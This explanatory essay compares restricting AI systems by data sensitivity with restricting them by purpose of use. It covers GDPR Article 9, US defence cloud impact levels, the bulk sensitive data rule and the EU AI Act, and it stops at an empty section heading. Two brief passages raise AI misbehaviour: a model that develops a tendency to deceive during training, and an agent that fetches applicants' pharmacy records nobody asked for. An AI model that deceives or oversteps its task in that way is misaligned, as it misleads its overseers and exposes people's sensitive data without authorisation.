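# Restricting AI by purpose of use rather than by data sensitivity

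## Two ways to restrict an AI system

Many of the restrictions that governments, employers and AI companies place on AI systems take one of two forms. A data-based limit allows or forbids a system according to the kind of data it processes. For example, a hospital may bar staff from pasting patient records into a chatbot, or a ministry may keep commercial AI tools away from classified files. A purpose-based limit allows or forbids a system according to the task it performs or the decision it informs. A rule that software may not refuse a loan without a human reviewer is purpose-based because it applies regardless of what data about the applicant the software processes.

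A data-based limit relies on a list of sensitive data, which are data that a law or policy singles out for extra protection. *Data Is What Data Does* (Solove, 2024) gives the usual entries: health, genetic and biometric data, race or ethnicity, sex life and sexual orientation, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, and trade union membership. Governments add classified information, and all other data count as ordinary. A purpose-based limit usually takes effect when an AI system is used for a consequential decision, meaning one with a legal or similarly serious effect on a person, such as a decision about credit, employment, care or the use of force.

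### Four cases

Whether data are sensitive and whether a use is consequential are separate questions. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, treats "Data & Input" and "Task & Output" as separate dimensions in its framework for classifying AI systems. Combining the two questions gives four cases.

| | Sensitive data | Ordinary data |
|---|---|---|
| **Low-stakes use** | Transcribing a clinic letter: only the data-based limit applies | Recommending recipes from grocery purchases: neither limit applies |
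| **Consequential use** | Deciding a patient's treatment: both limits apply | Refusing a loan on the strength of grocery purchases: only the purpose-based limit applies |

The two kinds of limit give different results for the clinic letter and the loan. In the clinic example, a doctor dictates a letter and a program types it up. A data-based limit applies because the letter is full of health data, even though the program decides nothing about the patient. People who worry mainly about bad decisions will think the limit blocks a useful tool for no reason, while people who worry about the letter leaking will think it works as it should, because a leak does harm whatever the program was for.

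Both limits apply to the treatment decision, but for different reasons, and satisfying one does little to satisfy the other. If the hospital removes names and other identifying details from the records, the case may move into the right-hand column, depending on how the list defines health data, but the patient's treatment will still depend on the output.

The loan example is more realistic than it may seem. For *Using Grocery Data for Credit Decisions*, Lee, Yang and Anderson (2024) worked with an Asian conglomerate that owns both a credit card issuer and a supermarket chain, and matched the shopping and payment records of 30,089 people. Even after controlling for income and credit scores, they found that people who bought cigarettes or energy drinks were more likely to miss card payments, while people who bought fresh milk or vinegar dressings were more likely to pay on time. They then simulated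 a lender that uses grocery data to screen applicants a second time. Among people with no credit score, the approval rate fell by about 7 percentage points for those who went on to default and by about 2 points for those who never missed a payment, so some reliable payers would have been refused a card because of their shopping. The lender's profit per approved customer rose by 1.46%. Grocery purchases are not usually listed as sensitive data, so a limit based on data sensitivity would have allowed this screening.

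The same kind of data can also help people. The University of Notre Dame's Mendoza College of Business describes a later study in Peru by the same three researchers, in which using retail purchase records raised card approvals for applicants with no credit history from 16% to as high as 48%. A purpose-based limit applies to those approvals as well as to the refusals, since both are credit decisions. The limit might be a ban, or only a requirement for a human reviewer or an explanation to the applicant.

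Neither limit applies to the recipes, and few people would want either to. But even data in this cell can be sensitive, because a year of grocery purchases can hint at a pregnancy or a religious diet.

### Four meanings of purpose

The word "purpose" covers at least four things, which people tend to conflate when they argue about purpose-based limits. In the loan case, the user's aim is to reduce the lender's bad debts. The task given to the model is to estimate from two years of receipts how likely the customer is to miss a payment. The decision is the lender's refusal, which the estimate informs. The effect is that the applicant goes without a card or borrows elsewhere on worse terms.

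The aim, task, decision and effect of an AI use can vary separately. Lee and colleagues note that a lender could instead run its grocery scoring on applicants who had failed the ordinary criteria, and approve those with good shopping habits. The aim and task would be much the same, but the scoring would lead to approvals rather than refusals. A journalist and a stalker can both ask a model to find a stranger's address, with very different aims. An effect can also be unintended. A lender that never considers ethnicity can still refuse one ethnic group more often if some item in the basket is a proxy, meaning unprotected data that stands in for protected data.

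Purpose-based limits, as defined above, attach to the task and the decision. A person's aim can't be observed directly, and the effect comes too late for a rule that has to operate beforehand, though both are reasons for having the rule. The task and the decision are also hard to pin down. The task is visible in the prompt, but "summarise this document" is the same instruction for a newsletter and for a witness statement. The decision is closer to the harm, but it is hard to define precisely. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, examined a Texas bill that defined a "decision" as anything with a material effect on a person's access to a job or a service. They argue that, under this definition, an employer who used a language model to help draft a job description might have had to write an impact assessment for it. Their example shows how the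 bottom row of the table can expand upward to include uses that nobody had in mind.

Medical-device law and the EU AI Act also rely on a product's intended purpose, which is the use its maker states for it. A customer may use the product for something else. *A new framework for global data regulation* (2023) calls this "off-label" use, as with medicines, and raises the concern that it falls outside rules tied to what the maker intended.

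AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps on their own, complicate the idea of a task. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) describe the user as setting the goal and the agent as choosing the means, which can include using other tools and other AI systems. A lender might tell an agent only to reduce defaults, and the agent might then fetch applicants' pharmacy records. Both kinds of limit would apply to that step, although no human had chosen it.

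Restricting an AI system by purpose also differs from restricting it by capability or by user. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, divides every use into five components: the domain, the purpose, the capability, the AI user and the AI subject. A limit by capability depends on what a system can do, before anyone has chosen data or a task for it. For example, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations matches the most advanced models, and it places extra duties on the model's maker. A limit by user depends on the identity of the person using the system. Such a limit could allow licensed doctors, but not members of the public, to use a diagnostic tool.

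The line between these kinds of restriction is not always clear. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) lists the ability to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects as one of a system's capabilities. By the definitions used here, a rule about whether a system can make such decisions would be a capability limit, while a rule about using it to decide someone's loan application would be purpose-based.

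### Who stands where

Someone has to write a restriction and someone has to follow it, and there are usually several parties between the people who build a model and the people it affects. The clinic-letter case involves at least five parties. The provider develops the model and supplies it to others. The cloud host, a company such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure, runs it on rented computers. The deployer is the organisation that uses it for a particular task, here the hospital. The user is the doctor who dictates. The person affected is the patient, who may never learn that a model was involved. Often there is a sixth party, a software firm that builds the transcription product on the provider's model and sells it to hospitals.

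One company can have several of these roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which is a research laboratory, a model provider and the operator of a chatbot. When a doctor pastes a letter into a public chatbot, the provider deals with the user directly. But when the hospital buys a finished product from a software firm, the provider may know only that the firm is a customer.

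Reed and colleagues observe that developers know the limitations and failure modes of their models but not how people will use them, while users know what they are using the model for but may not know about failures already found earlier in the chain. They conclude that no single party has a complete picture. The four meanings of purpose are also divided among the parties. In the loan case, the provider might see the task, if it sees anything. The lender knows its aim and makes the decision, and only the applicant experiences the effect.

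Limits can be set at any point in the chain of parties that supply and use an AI system. A legislature can restrict the deployer, a hospital can restrict its own doctors, and a provider can restrict its customers through a usage policy, which is a contractual list of permitted and forbidden uses. A dispute over limits of this last kind led to the 2026 litigation between Anthropic, which provides the Claude models, and the US Department of War.

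### Why general-purpose models strain the rules

For most of the history of software, the choice between restricting by data sensitivity and restricting by purpose mattered less, because each program was built to use particular data for a particular purpose. A credit-scoring program, for example, took a set list of facts about an applicant and produced a score, so approving the program was nearly the same as approving its use.

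A general-purpose model is one that can perform many tasks its maker did not specify. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are the main example. The difference between these models and task-specific systems begins in training. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) explains that builders train a task-specific system to reproduce the correct answers in a set of examples, such as whether past borrowers repaid. The builders of a language model hide words in a vast body of text and train the model to fill them in. To do this well, the model has to form an internal representation of language, which turns out to be useful for tasks nobody trained it on. The same model can write children's stories, draft legal documents, produce computer code or assess a job applicant.

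Adding a new use also takes almost no money or effort. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a study of British policing, Relins and Birks (2026) point out that the model that drafts an officer's email can also summarise a witness statement or triage a safeguarding referral, and that each further application requires only a new prompt. A police force that once had to buy, test and approve a separate tool for each job can now move from the top row of the table to the bottom by typing a sentence, without a new purchase or approval. Moving between columns is no harder, because the text box that accepts a shopping list also accepts a pathology report.

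General-purpose models are also harder to test. An evaluator can check a credit-scoring program against borrowers whose outcomes are known and count its errors, and the result will be informative for other banks that use the program for the same job. Wang and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model has no specific job to be tested on. Evaluators instead test broad abilities such as reasoning, and a good score on those is weak evidence of how well the model will do any particular job. If so, a regulator cannot certify the model once for every use. A model used for transcription would have to be evaluated for that job, and evaluated again when it starts suggesting treatments.

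Wang and colleagues would have regulation target use cases and their impact. They say the different uses of one model tend to share only technical features, such as the model's size and the computing power behind it, which are poor guides to harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate the large companies that develop the most advanced models, arguing that some dangers arise before there is any use to regulate. For instance, a tendency to deceive would form during training, and the model's customers would have little ability to detect it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) adds that every system built on a model inherits that model's capabilities, which no single application reveals.

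The two camps are mostly concerned with different harms. Whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon depends on the model, and lists of sensitive data or consequential decisions were not designed to assess that risk. The refused loan and the wrong treatment result from how a system is used, and it is still an open question whether to prevent such harms by restricting types of data or purposes of use.

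People who have studied the choice between restricting AI by data sensitivity and by purpose still disagree on four questions. The first is whether anyone can tell how sensitive data are by looking at them. Data-based limits depend on this, but Solove denies that the data alone can settle anything that matters for regulation. The second is whether a rule can define a purpose precisely enough for two people to agree on which uses it covers, and whether they could recognise such a use when the user has reason to disguise it. The third is who may set the limit, since the legislature, the customer and the provider each have a claim. The fourth is whether a provider, who may be several contracts away from the decision, can find out what its model is doing there, or stop it.

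## The case for restricting by data

A hospital can enforce a ban on putting patient records into a public chatbot without knowing what its doctors plan to ask. The records system can label a file as health data when a doctor creates it, and the label can stay on the file when a colleague copies it or sends it to another department. Software can then read the label and block the upload. If a record still turns up on the chatbot company's servers, the hospital knows someone broke the rule, whatever the reason. A rule against using the chatbot to choose treatments would be harder to police, because someone would have to read the conversation and judge whether a doctor asked about a dose to make a decision or just out of curiosity.

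A data-based limit also guards against unforeseen uses. A list of forbidden tasks will tend to lag behind what people ask of a general-purpose model, but the model can't use a record it never received, whatever the task.

Data can lose its label when someone re-enters it by hand. If a doctor retypes a diagnosis into a chat window, the health data arrives without its label, and software that relies on the words alone may misclassify it. The argument is therefore strongest for an institution that controls both its data and the machines that store it, and few institutions control them as tightly as the military.

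### Classified data and the defence cloud

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets out how US officials classify information. An official with the authority to classify a document judges how much its disclosure would harm national security. The official labels it Confidential if disclosure could be expected to cause damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Each paragraph is marked as well as the whole document, and anyone who later uses a Secret paragraph in a new document has to carry the marking over. A reader needs a security clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a "need to know", meaning that their official work requires the information. The need to know is a small test of purpose in a system otherwise based on labels.

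The government also protects a large body of unclassified material, such as personnel files and technical drawings of weapons. It calls this controlled unclassified information.

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the US military's networks, turns these labels into requirements for cloud companies. Its security guide sorts data into four "impact levels", numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6. The numbering skips 1 and 3 because DISA merged those levels into their neighbours without renumbering the rest, according to FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide*.

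| Impact level | Data it admits |
|---|---|
| 2 | Public information, and unclassified information that needs little protection |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information |
| 5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs stronger protection, and unclassified national security systems |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret |

A vendor that wants to run a language model on military data has to put it in a cloud service authorised for the right level. The usual route starts with FedRAMP, the federal government's programme for vetting cloud services, in which an independent assessor tests the service against a catalogue of security controls. The vendor must then meet the military's extra controls, which DISA's *Cloud Computing SRG v1r3* (2018) calls "FedRAMP+". At the higher levels, these controls also cover the vendor's staff and the other customers who share its machines. If the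 vendor shows that it meets the requirements, DISA grants a provisional authorisation. It is provisional because the military unit that wants the service, known as the mission owner, must still accept the risk for its own system.

Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* dates the current release to December 2025 and describes compliance as mandatory for any company that hosts the department's information. DISA now publishes separate guides for cloud companies and mission owners. According to Schellman, a firm that assesses vendors' security, the new arrangement also lets vendors reuse FedRAMP evidence for levels 4, 5 and 6. Previously, it counted only towards level 2.

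The government is extending similar duties to its contractors in general. Starks (2026), in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish*, reported in October that forthcoming rules on controlled unclassified information would make contractors adopt federal cybersecurity standards and report breaches within 72 hours. Contractors can meet that deadline only if they recognise breaches quickly, and a marked file on the wrong server is easy to recognise.

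### Article 9 of the GDPR

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, starts by forbidding anyone to process "special categories" of personal data. These are essentially the categories Solove lists, from health to trade union membership. Processing means almost any operation, including collecting data, storing them and feeding them to a model. Biometric data count only when someone processes them to identify a particular person, so an ordinary staff photograph does not automatically fall under the ban.

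The ban has ten exceptions. Some depend on the person the data describes: explicit consent, data that the person has plainly made public, or an emergency in which the person can't consent. Others depend on what the data is used for: employment and social security law, medical care, public health, legal claims, research and archives, and any substantial public interest that a law sets out. A church, union or similar non-profit body may also process data about its own members. An organisation that relies on an exception also needs one of the ordinary legal grounds that the GDPR requires for all personal data.

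For the clinic letter, the hospital can rely on the exception for medical care, provided that the people handling the letter are under a duty of secrecy. An AI company that wants a million such letters to train a model would need a different exception, because medical care would hardly cover training. Since Article 9 is a ban with exceptions, the company has to justify itself before it touches the data. The article's list of data types determines who has to give a reason, but the exceptions determine which reasons are good enough, and most of them name a purpose. Article 9 is therefore less purely data-based than its list suggests.

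The European Commission has proposed loosening this regime in its Digital Omnibus package. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes an eleventh exception, Article 9(2)(k), for special-category data that end up in AI training sets. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) presented a revised draft to member governments in February 2026, and they were still commenting on it in March. Latvia objected in comments to the Council that an exception for a single technology would undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies.

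Another part of the proposal could stop a label from travelling with the data. The Council of European Dentists (CED, 2026) points out that data would count as personal only for an organisation with reasonable means of identifying the person. A patient's file could then be health data at the hospital but unregulated at the AI company that receives it without a name. CED concludes that the company could analyse the file, sell it or train a model on it without following the GDPR's rules on sensitive data.

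The EU's ban also makes bias harder to detect. To find out whether a hiring model treats ethnic groups differently, a tester usually has to know the applicants' ethnicity, which is one of the special categories. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology legislation, records a provisional agreement of 7 May 2026 to amend the AI Act so that developers may process special-category data to detect bias. The European Parliament backed the amending text by 423 votes to 57.

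### The US rule on bulk sensitive data

The US has no general privacy law like the GDPR, but since 2025 it has had a data-based limit with criminal penalties. *Justice Department Issues Final Rule to Address Urgent National Security Risks* describes the rule, which restricts deals that would give six "countries of concern" access to Americans' data: China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The rule also covers companies at least half owned by these countries or their firms, and people who live in those countries or work for such companies.

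A US company first asks whether the other party falls into one of these groups. It then checks the type and quantity of the data, adding up the previous 12 months. The rule applies above these thresholds:

| Type of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Three related types of biological data, such as data on proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as voice prints | 1,000 people |
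| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Identifiers such as social security numbers | 100,000 people |

A dataset that mixes types of data is subject to the lowest threshold that applies to any of them. The rule covers any amount of location data from listed sensitive areas, and any amount of data that a seller markets as linked to government staff. It also counts anonymised and encrypted data in full, so removing names does not bring a dataset under a threshold.

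The last step is to check the type of deal. The rule prohibits data brokerage, such as the sale of a dataset, and any deal that gives access to bulk genomic or related biological data. It allows vendor, employment and most investment agreements only under certain conditions. Suppose an American hospital group hires a firm in Shanghai to run a transcription model over letters about 50,000 patients. This is a vendor agreement involving health data above the threshold. Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz (2026), in *Act before the notice arrives*, list the conditions: the group must follow federal security requirements meant to keep the firm from accessing the data, run a written compliance programme, commission an independent audit every year and keep records for ten years. The security requirements are hard to reconcile with this agreement, because the firm is hired to process the letters' contents.

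The rule took effect in April 2025, and its audit and reporting duties followed in October. As of August 2026, Anderson and colleagues put the maximum civil penalty at $377,700 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, with up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. Private plaintiffs have also begun to use the rule, arguing that a forbidden transfer makes the interception of users' communications unlawful. In June 2026 a federal court in Illinois let one such case, against the advertising company Index Exchange, go forward.

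A purpose-based limit would make little sense here. The Department of Justice fears that foreign governments will use the data for blackmail, espionage and the intimidation of activists, and American regulators cannot inspect what a foreign intelligence service does with data it has obtained. Controlling access to the data may be the only limit available when the law cannot be enforced against the eventual user. The department's *Data Security* page describes the prohibitions as "effectively export controls".

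### Which data belong on the list

The legal scholar Paul Ohm noticed that almost every privacy law protected sensitive information, but hardly anyone had explained the idea. In *Sensitive Information*, Ohm (2015) surveyed dozens of laws and regulations to find out why lists like these include some kinds of data and not others. He found that the protected categories had four factors in common: the information was connected to some harm, the harm was reasonably probable, people tended to share the information in confidence, and the risk worried the majority.

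Ohm also recommended revising the lists through "threat modelling", a method in which computer security specialists ask who might attack a system, what the attacker wants and how the attack would work. Ohm applied these questions to large databases and concluded that the law should add location data and some metadata, meaning data about a communication such as its time and recipient. Tech Policy Press' *The Expanding Scope of “Sensitive Data” Across US State Privacy Laws* finds that state privacy laws now typically include precise location, and that newer ones keep adding categories. On this account, a list is a set of predictions about harm, which legislators can correct as the threats change.

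Ohm (2025) returned to the subject in *Focusing Privacy Law*, with an argument about who has to apply the rules. Ohm also supports laws about particular uses, but thinks that laws about sensitive data draw brighter lines. The main example is faceprints. A 2008 Illinois law requires companies to get written consent before collecting anyone's face geometry, whatever the purpose. A use-based law would instead regulate identifying people, and would affect a company less if it collected faceprints for some other reason. Under the Illinois approach, a company has to find its faceprints, label them and handle them separately. It may even split a database in two, with tighter access to the sensitive part.

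Bright-line rules are also easier for a regulator with few staff to enforce. Ohm notes that the privacy division of the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer regulator, has had only 40 to 45 employees. A staff that small can more easily check whether a company obtained consent for a faceprint than reconstruct everything the company later did with it.

Ohm also argues that a limit attached to data can follow the data from one company to another. Older US laws often protect information only when particular institutions hold it, so a health record loses its protection when it reaches an app that is not a healthcare provider. Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, protects consumer health data regardless of which industry holds it.

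A bright-line rule also blocks harmless uses. Companies complain that the Illinois law gets in the way of filters that turn a face into a cartoon, and one avatar app has been sued under it. Ohm calls the example somewhat trivial, which seems fair, but the objection is stronger when a rule blocks medical research. A second objection is that software can infer sensitive facts from ordinary data, which Ohm thinks careful drafting can address.

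### Why collection matters

Much of the case for data-based limits took shape in 2014, during a debate over whether to stop regulating data collection and regulate only data use. Craig Mundie, a longtime Microsoft technologist, proposed this change in *Foreign Affairs*, and a council of science advisers to President Obama that included Mundie took a similar position. In comments to the US government, Bedoya and Vladeck quote the council's advice to focus on "actual uses", meaning specific events that can harm someone.

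Chris Hoofnagle, a privacy scholar at Berkeley, replied in an essay that year. One of his objections was that the council did not count analysis as a use. Under its scheme, a company could gather records of a person's purchases, movements and friendships and infer that the person's marriage was failing, and no rule would apply until the company acted on the result. Hoofnagle also rejected the description of use-only regulation as pragmatic. Mundie presented it as a realistic response to the "data exhaust" that modern products give off, but Library Chronicles' *Data use regulation* (2014) points out that technology companies had designed the products to produce that data.

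The security expert Bruce Schneier endorsed the essay. In *The Concerted Effort to Remove Data Collection Restrictions*, Schneier (2014) also suspected that companies accepted limits on use because they expected to loosen them gradually once they had the data. This is a guess about motives, but limits on collection are harder to get around, because a company can't analyse records it never collected, however quickly it can change its terms of use.

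Stored data also create risks that have little to do with the collector's plans. Thieves can steal a database, a curious employee can browse it, and a court can order the company to hand it over. A rule about what the company may decide does not bind any of them. Justin Brookman and G.S. Hans made the broader case in an essay whose title calls surveillance a "de facto privacy harm", in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Big Data and Privacy Paper Collection* (2021).

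These arguments are reasons not to rely on use rules alone, but they do not show that limits on data are enough. Schneier wanted to regulate both collection and use.

### What a data-based limit leaves undecided

Permission to hold data is different from permission to act on them. Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* describes impact level 5 authorisation as allowing the "processing and storage" of controlled unclassified and national security information. A model in that cloud could summarise maintenance logs or rank people as targets under the same authorisation. Other military rules may apply to the ranking, but the impact level does not govern it. Anthropic's Claude was already cleared for classified work when the company and the Department of War fell out over how the military could use it.

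The bulk data rule is just as narrow. The Department of Justice says the rule does not regulate how Americans collect, process or use data within the US. An American lender could run a million people's health records through a credit model without breaching this rule, as long as nobody connected to a country of concern gained access.

Article 9 comes closer to controlling use, because an organisation that relies on the exception for medical care must be providing medical care. But the article sets no standard for how well a model chooses treatments. A hospital can fully comply with it, store every record securely and still give a patient the wrong drug on the model's advice.

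## The case for restricting by use

A purpose-based limit applies directly to a decision such as the hospital's choice of drug. It might require the hospital to test the model's advice before relying on it, or to have a doctor approve each prescription. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove has argued that privacy law as a whole should shift in this direction, and several recent AI laws apply to listed uses rather than listed types of data.

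### Solove's argument

Solove starts from the premise that data do harm only through what people do with them. *What's Privacy Good for?* (Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan, 2025) repeats his example of a religious leader, who may want everyone to know about the role but does not want anyone to discriminate because of it. Religion is one of the GDPR's special categories of data, but secrecy would not help someone who preaches in public, while a ban on discrimination would.

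The next premise is that lists of sensitive data are arbitrary. Solove finds no coherent theory that explains which categories belong on them. The lists already described seem to support this. The GDPR's special categories include religion and trade union membership but not bank records or precise location, while the US rule on bulk data covers bank records and precise location but not religion or union membership. A defender could reply that the two lists serve different purposes, since a foreign intelligence service has more use for an official's movements than for their union membership, but would then be conceding Solove's point that sensitivity depends on what someone might do with the data. Ohm makes a similar concession when defending the lists, because he explains them by the harm that tends to follow from each kind of information.

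Solove also objects that many categories of sensitive data have unclear boundaries, and that ordinary data can often serve as a proxy for sensitive data. Many privacy laws therefore protect any data from which someone could infer a sensitive fact. Solove argues that this makes nearly all personal data sensitive, and that most organisations are already breaking the law on a vast scale.

Solove concludes that the law should make protection proportionate to the harm and risk involved in collecting, using and transferring data, and rejects basing it on the type of data alone. This standard is broader than a rule about use alone. For example, a company that stores a million clinic letters creates a risk of leaks even if it never opens them, and a regulator applying the standard could demand better security.

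Even if every harm comes from some use, controlling the data may be the easier way for the law to prevent it, and may be the only way when the user is a foreign government. The case for purpose-based limits therefore also depends on regulators being able to find out about uses and judge how harmful they are, preferably before anyone gets hurt.

### The 2014 report on big data

In the 2014 debate over collection and use, President Obama's science advisers reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. Obama had ordered a review of big data and privacy that January and asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) to cover the technology. Solove thinks that lists of sensitive data are a mistake in principle, whereas PCAST's *Big Data and Privacy* (2014) argued that limits on collection would not work in practice.

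Sensors collect more data than their task requires. A home alarm that responds to gestures may contain an ordinary phone camera, which also records everything else in the room. Companies can also combine datasets that each had a limited purpose, and the combination can identify people or reveal facts that no single dataset contained. In the council's view, nobody can know at the time of collection what a dataset will eventually reveal, because the algorithm that extracts the information may not exist yet.

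The council also considered the usual safeguards weak. It wrote that "only in some fantasy world" do people read privacy notices before agreeing to them. On anonymisation, it cited work by Latanya Sweeney and colleagues, who matched public profiles from a genome project to voter rolls by birth date, sex and postcode. They also searched attached documents for hidden names. Between 84% and 97% of the names they put to profiles were correct. On deletion, the council thought policymakers should assume that data are permanent once created.

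If regulators can neither prevent data from being collected nor ensure it is destroyed, they can only restrict its use. The council attributed harm to the combination of data and the program run on it. For example, a program that analyses health records and genomes might find someone a better treatment, or an insurer might use the same analysis to refuse to cover that person.

The council also described how a use limit might work technically. The owner of a file attaches tags that state which uses are allowed, and software checks the tags before it runs. The system then tags the results, based on the tags on the inputs, the program and the intended use. A log records each access so that an auditor can look for violations. US intelligence agencies already had such systems, and the council thought they could spread within five years if there was enough demand.

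This scheme has the same weakness as the hospital's labels for health data. A doctor who retypes a record's contents leaves the tag behind, whether it reads "for treatment only" or "health record". The council acknowledged that anyone who can see data on a screen can copy them. Purpose tags therefore suit the same institutions as data-based limits.

The council's working group included Mundie and Eric Schmidt of Google, both from companies with a stake in the outcome. This lends some support to Schneier's suspicion about why industry preferred limits on use, but it does not refute the technical argument, which has held up fairly well on anonymisation and inference. The definition of use is weaker, and Hoofnagle objected to it because it excluded analysis.

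### Can anyone measure the harm?

A rule proportionate to harm requires someone to estimate the harm in advance. *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* (2024) explains why this is difficult. A statistician may be able to calculate how likely a snoop was to discover a sensitive fact about someone, but it is much harder to predict what the snoop will do with the fact or how it will affect that person. *Technocracy, pseudoscience and performative compliance* (2023) raises the same doubt about a method from the US standards agency NIST that asks organisations to score the likelihood and impact of privacy problems.

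The legal scholar Margot Kaminski takes the criticism further in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), which examines laws that treat the harms of AI as risks to be assessed and reduced. Regulators can count car crashes and wrong doses of medicine, and they can observe identity theft, but they struggle to measure a loss of dignity or autonomy. A system that rewards measurement tends to overlook such harms. Numbers can also hide political choices. When American regulators decided how much of a carcinogen to allow in food, they converted the results of animal studies to humans with a factor of one hundred. The factor looked scientific, but the regulators had chosen it largely by intuition.

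Kaminski has two further objections to most laws of this type. These laws tend to be written on the assumption that people will use the technology and that the task is to fix it, so they are poor at stopping uses that should not happen at all. They also rarely compensate the people who get hurt.

Other critics think Solove's idea of a privacy harm is too broad. Angel and Calo (2024), in *Distinguishing Privacy Law*, argue that the field has grown to cover everything from consumer manipulation to algorithmic bias because scholars stopped trying to define what makes a harm a privacy harm. Solove (2026), in *Against Privacy Essentialism*, replies that privacy is a family of related problems with no single essence, and that excluding some of them from the definition may leave people unprotected. This dispute matters less for AI rules than for privacy law, because a lender's refusal may need regulating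 whether or not it counts as a privacy violation.

Some evidence suggests that people can judge harm consistently. Gajavalli and colleagues asked 400 college and university students to imagine an AI system that infers personal traits and uses them either to predict who will drop out of a course or to choose job candidates. The students rated 14 possible harms, such as bias, stress and manipulation, for six types of data. Their ratings of the different harms were correlated strongly enough for the researchers to treat them as measures of one underlying quantity.

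The survey supports Solove in one important respect, because students saw different risks in different uses of the same data. They thought that using data on motivation or problem-solving would be harmful in predicting dropouts but not in hiring. They also mostly denied that the data were inherently private, except for data on disabilities and emotional states. But students differed in what they feared. On a scale from −2 to 2, white students rated the claim that motivation would be an unreliable basis for predicting dropouts at −0.26 on average, and non-white students rated it at 0.20. A regulator would have to decide whose view counts. The survey also measured what students expected to happen, and their expectations could be wrong even where they were consistent.

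Harm is easier to classify once it has happened. *Enhancing Privacy, Neglecting Harms* (2026) sorted real privacy incidents using a scheme by Danielle Citron and Solove, with categories such as physical, economic and reputational harm. The scheme covered much of what the researchers found, but they had to add a category for mass surveillance. Classifying past harm is useful to a court, but a lender choosing a credit model needs to know beforehand which rules apply.

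Legislators have mostly avoided the problem by judging harm in advance for whole classes of decisions. If the law already lists lending as consequential, a bank does not have to estimate how much refusing a loan will hurt a particular applicant. This approach is easier to apply than Solove's standard, but it again requires someone to decide what goes on a list.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems into tiers, mainly by use. The top tier is prohibited practices, such as an employer using AI to read workers' emotions for anything other than medical or safety reasons. In 2026 the AI part of the Digital Omnibus amended the Act to add more prohibited categories, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Tech Jacks Solutions, writing before the final vote, described one of them as covering systems designed to generate intimate images of people without their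 consent. These bans partly answer Kaminski's worry that risk-based laws never rule a use out.

The next tier is high-risk AI. A system falls into it if it is part of a product already covered by EU safety law, such as certain medical devices, or if its use appears in Annex III. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields in Annex III, and Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* adds law enforcement and credit scoring. Biometrics are a type of data, so even this list is not based purely on purpose.

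The system's classification depends on the provider's stated purpose for it, and the provider does the classifying. If the system falls within Annex III, the provider can still argue that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider cannot make this argument if the system profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics.

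A high-risk classification brings duties before and after sale. The provider has to manage risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation and design the system so that a human can oversee it. Before putting the system on the market, it must also show that the system meets the Act's requirements, which it can assess itself for most Annex III uses. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign someone competent to oversee the system. Public bodies and some private deployers also have to assess how the use could affect people's fundamental rights. Some systems below this tier have only transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot, and most other uses have no special duties.

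Most of the high-risk regime is not yet in force. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendments postponed it. They took effect on 27 July, as Lewis Silkin reports in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. The fundamental rights assessment moves to the Annex III date, as Agent Liability EU had expected in *Digital Omnibus AI Act Delay Explained*. Nobody yet knows how honestly providers will classify their own products under these rules.

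### "High-impact" AI in the US government

The US has no general equivalent of the AI Act, but the White House budget office (OMB) restricts how federal agencies use AI. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, an April 2025 memorandum, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. This single category replaced the several levels of the Biden administration's policy, according to ML Strategies' *OMB Issues New Guidance* (2025). The category covers decisions about civil rights, health and safety, and access to things such as housing, credit and employment. Mondaq's *Watch What the Federal Government Does, Not What It Says* lists the medical examples, including diagnosis, treatment and the allocation of care under public insurance.

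A system counts as high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with legal or similarly significant effect (quoted in Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*). The agency using the system decides whether it meets this test. If it does, the agency must test the system before deployment and assess its likely impact, among other duties. The agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements for a pilot programme, or where following them would make people less safe (DLA Piper, 2025).

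Much depends on how "principal" is interpreted. A benefits officer might refuse a claim after reading a model's recommendation, the claimant's file and a colleague's notes. The agency could describe the recommendation as one consideration among several, even if the officer follows the model nearly every time.

### Colorado's two laws

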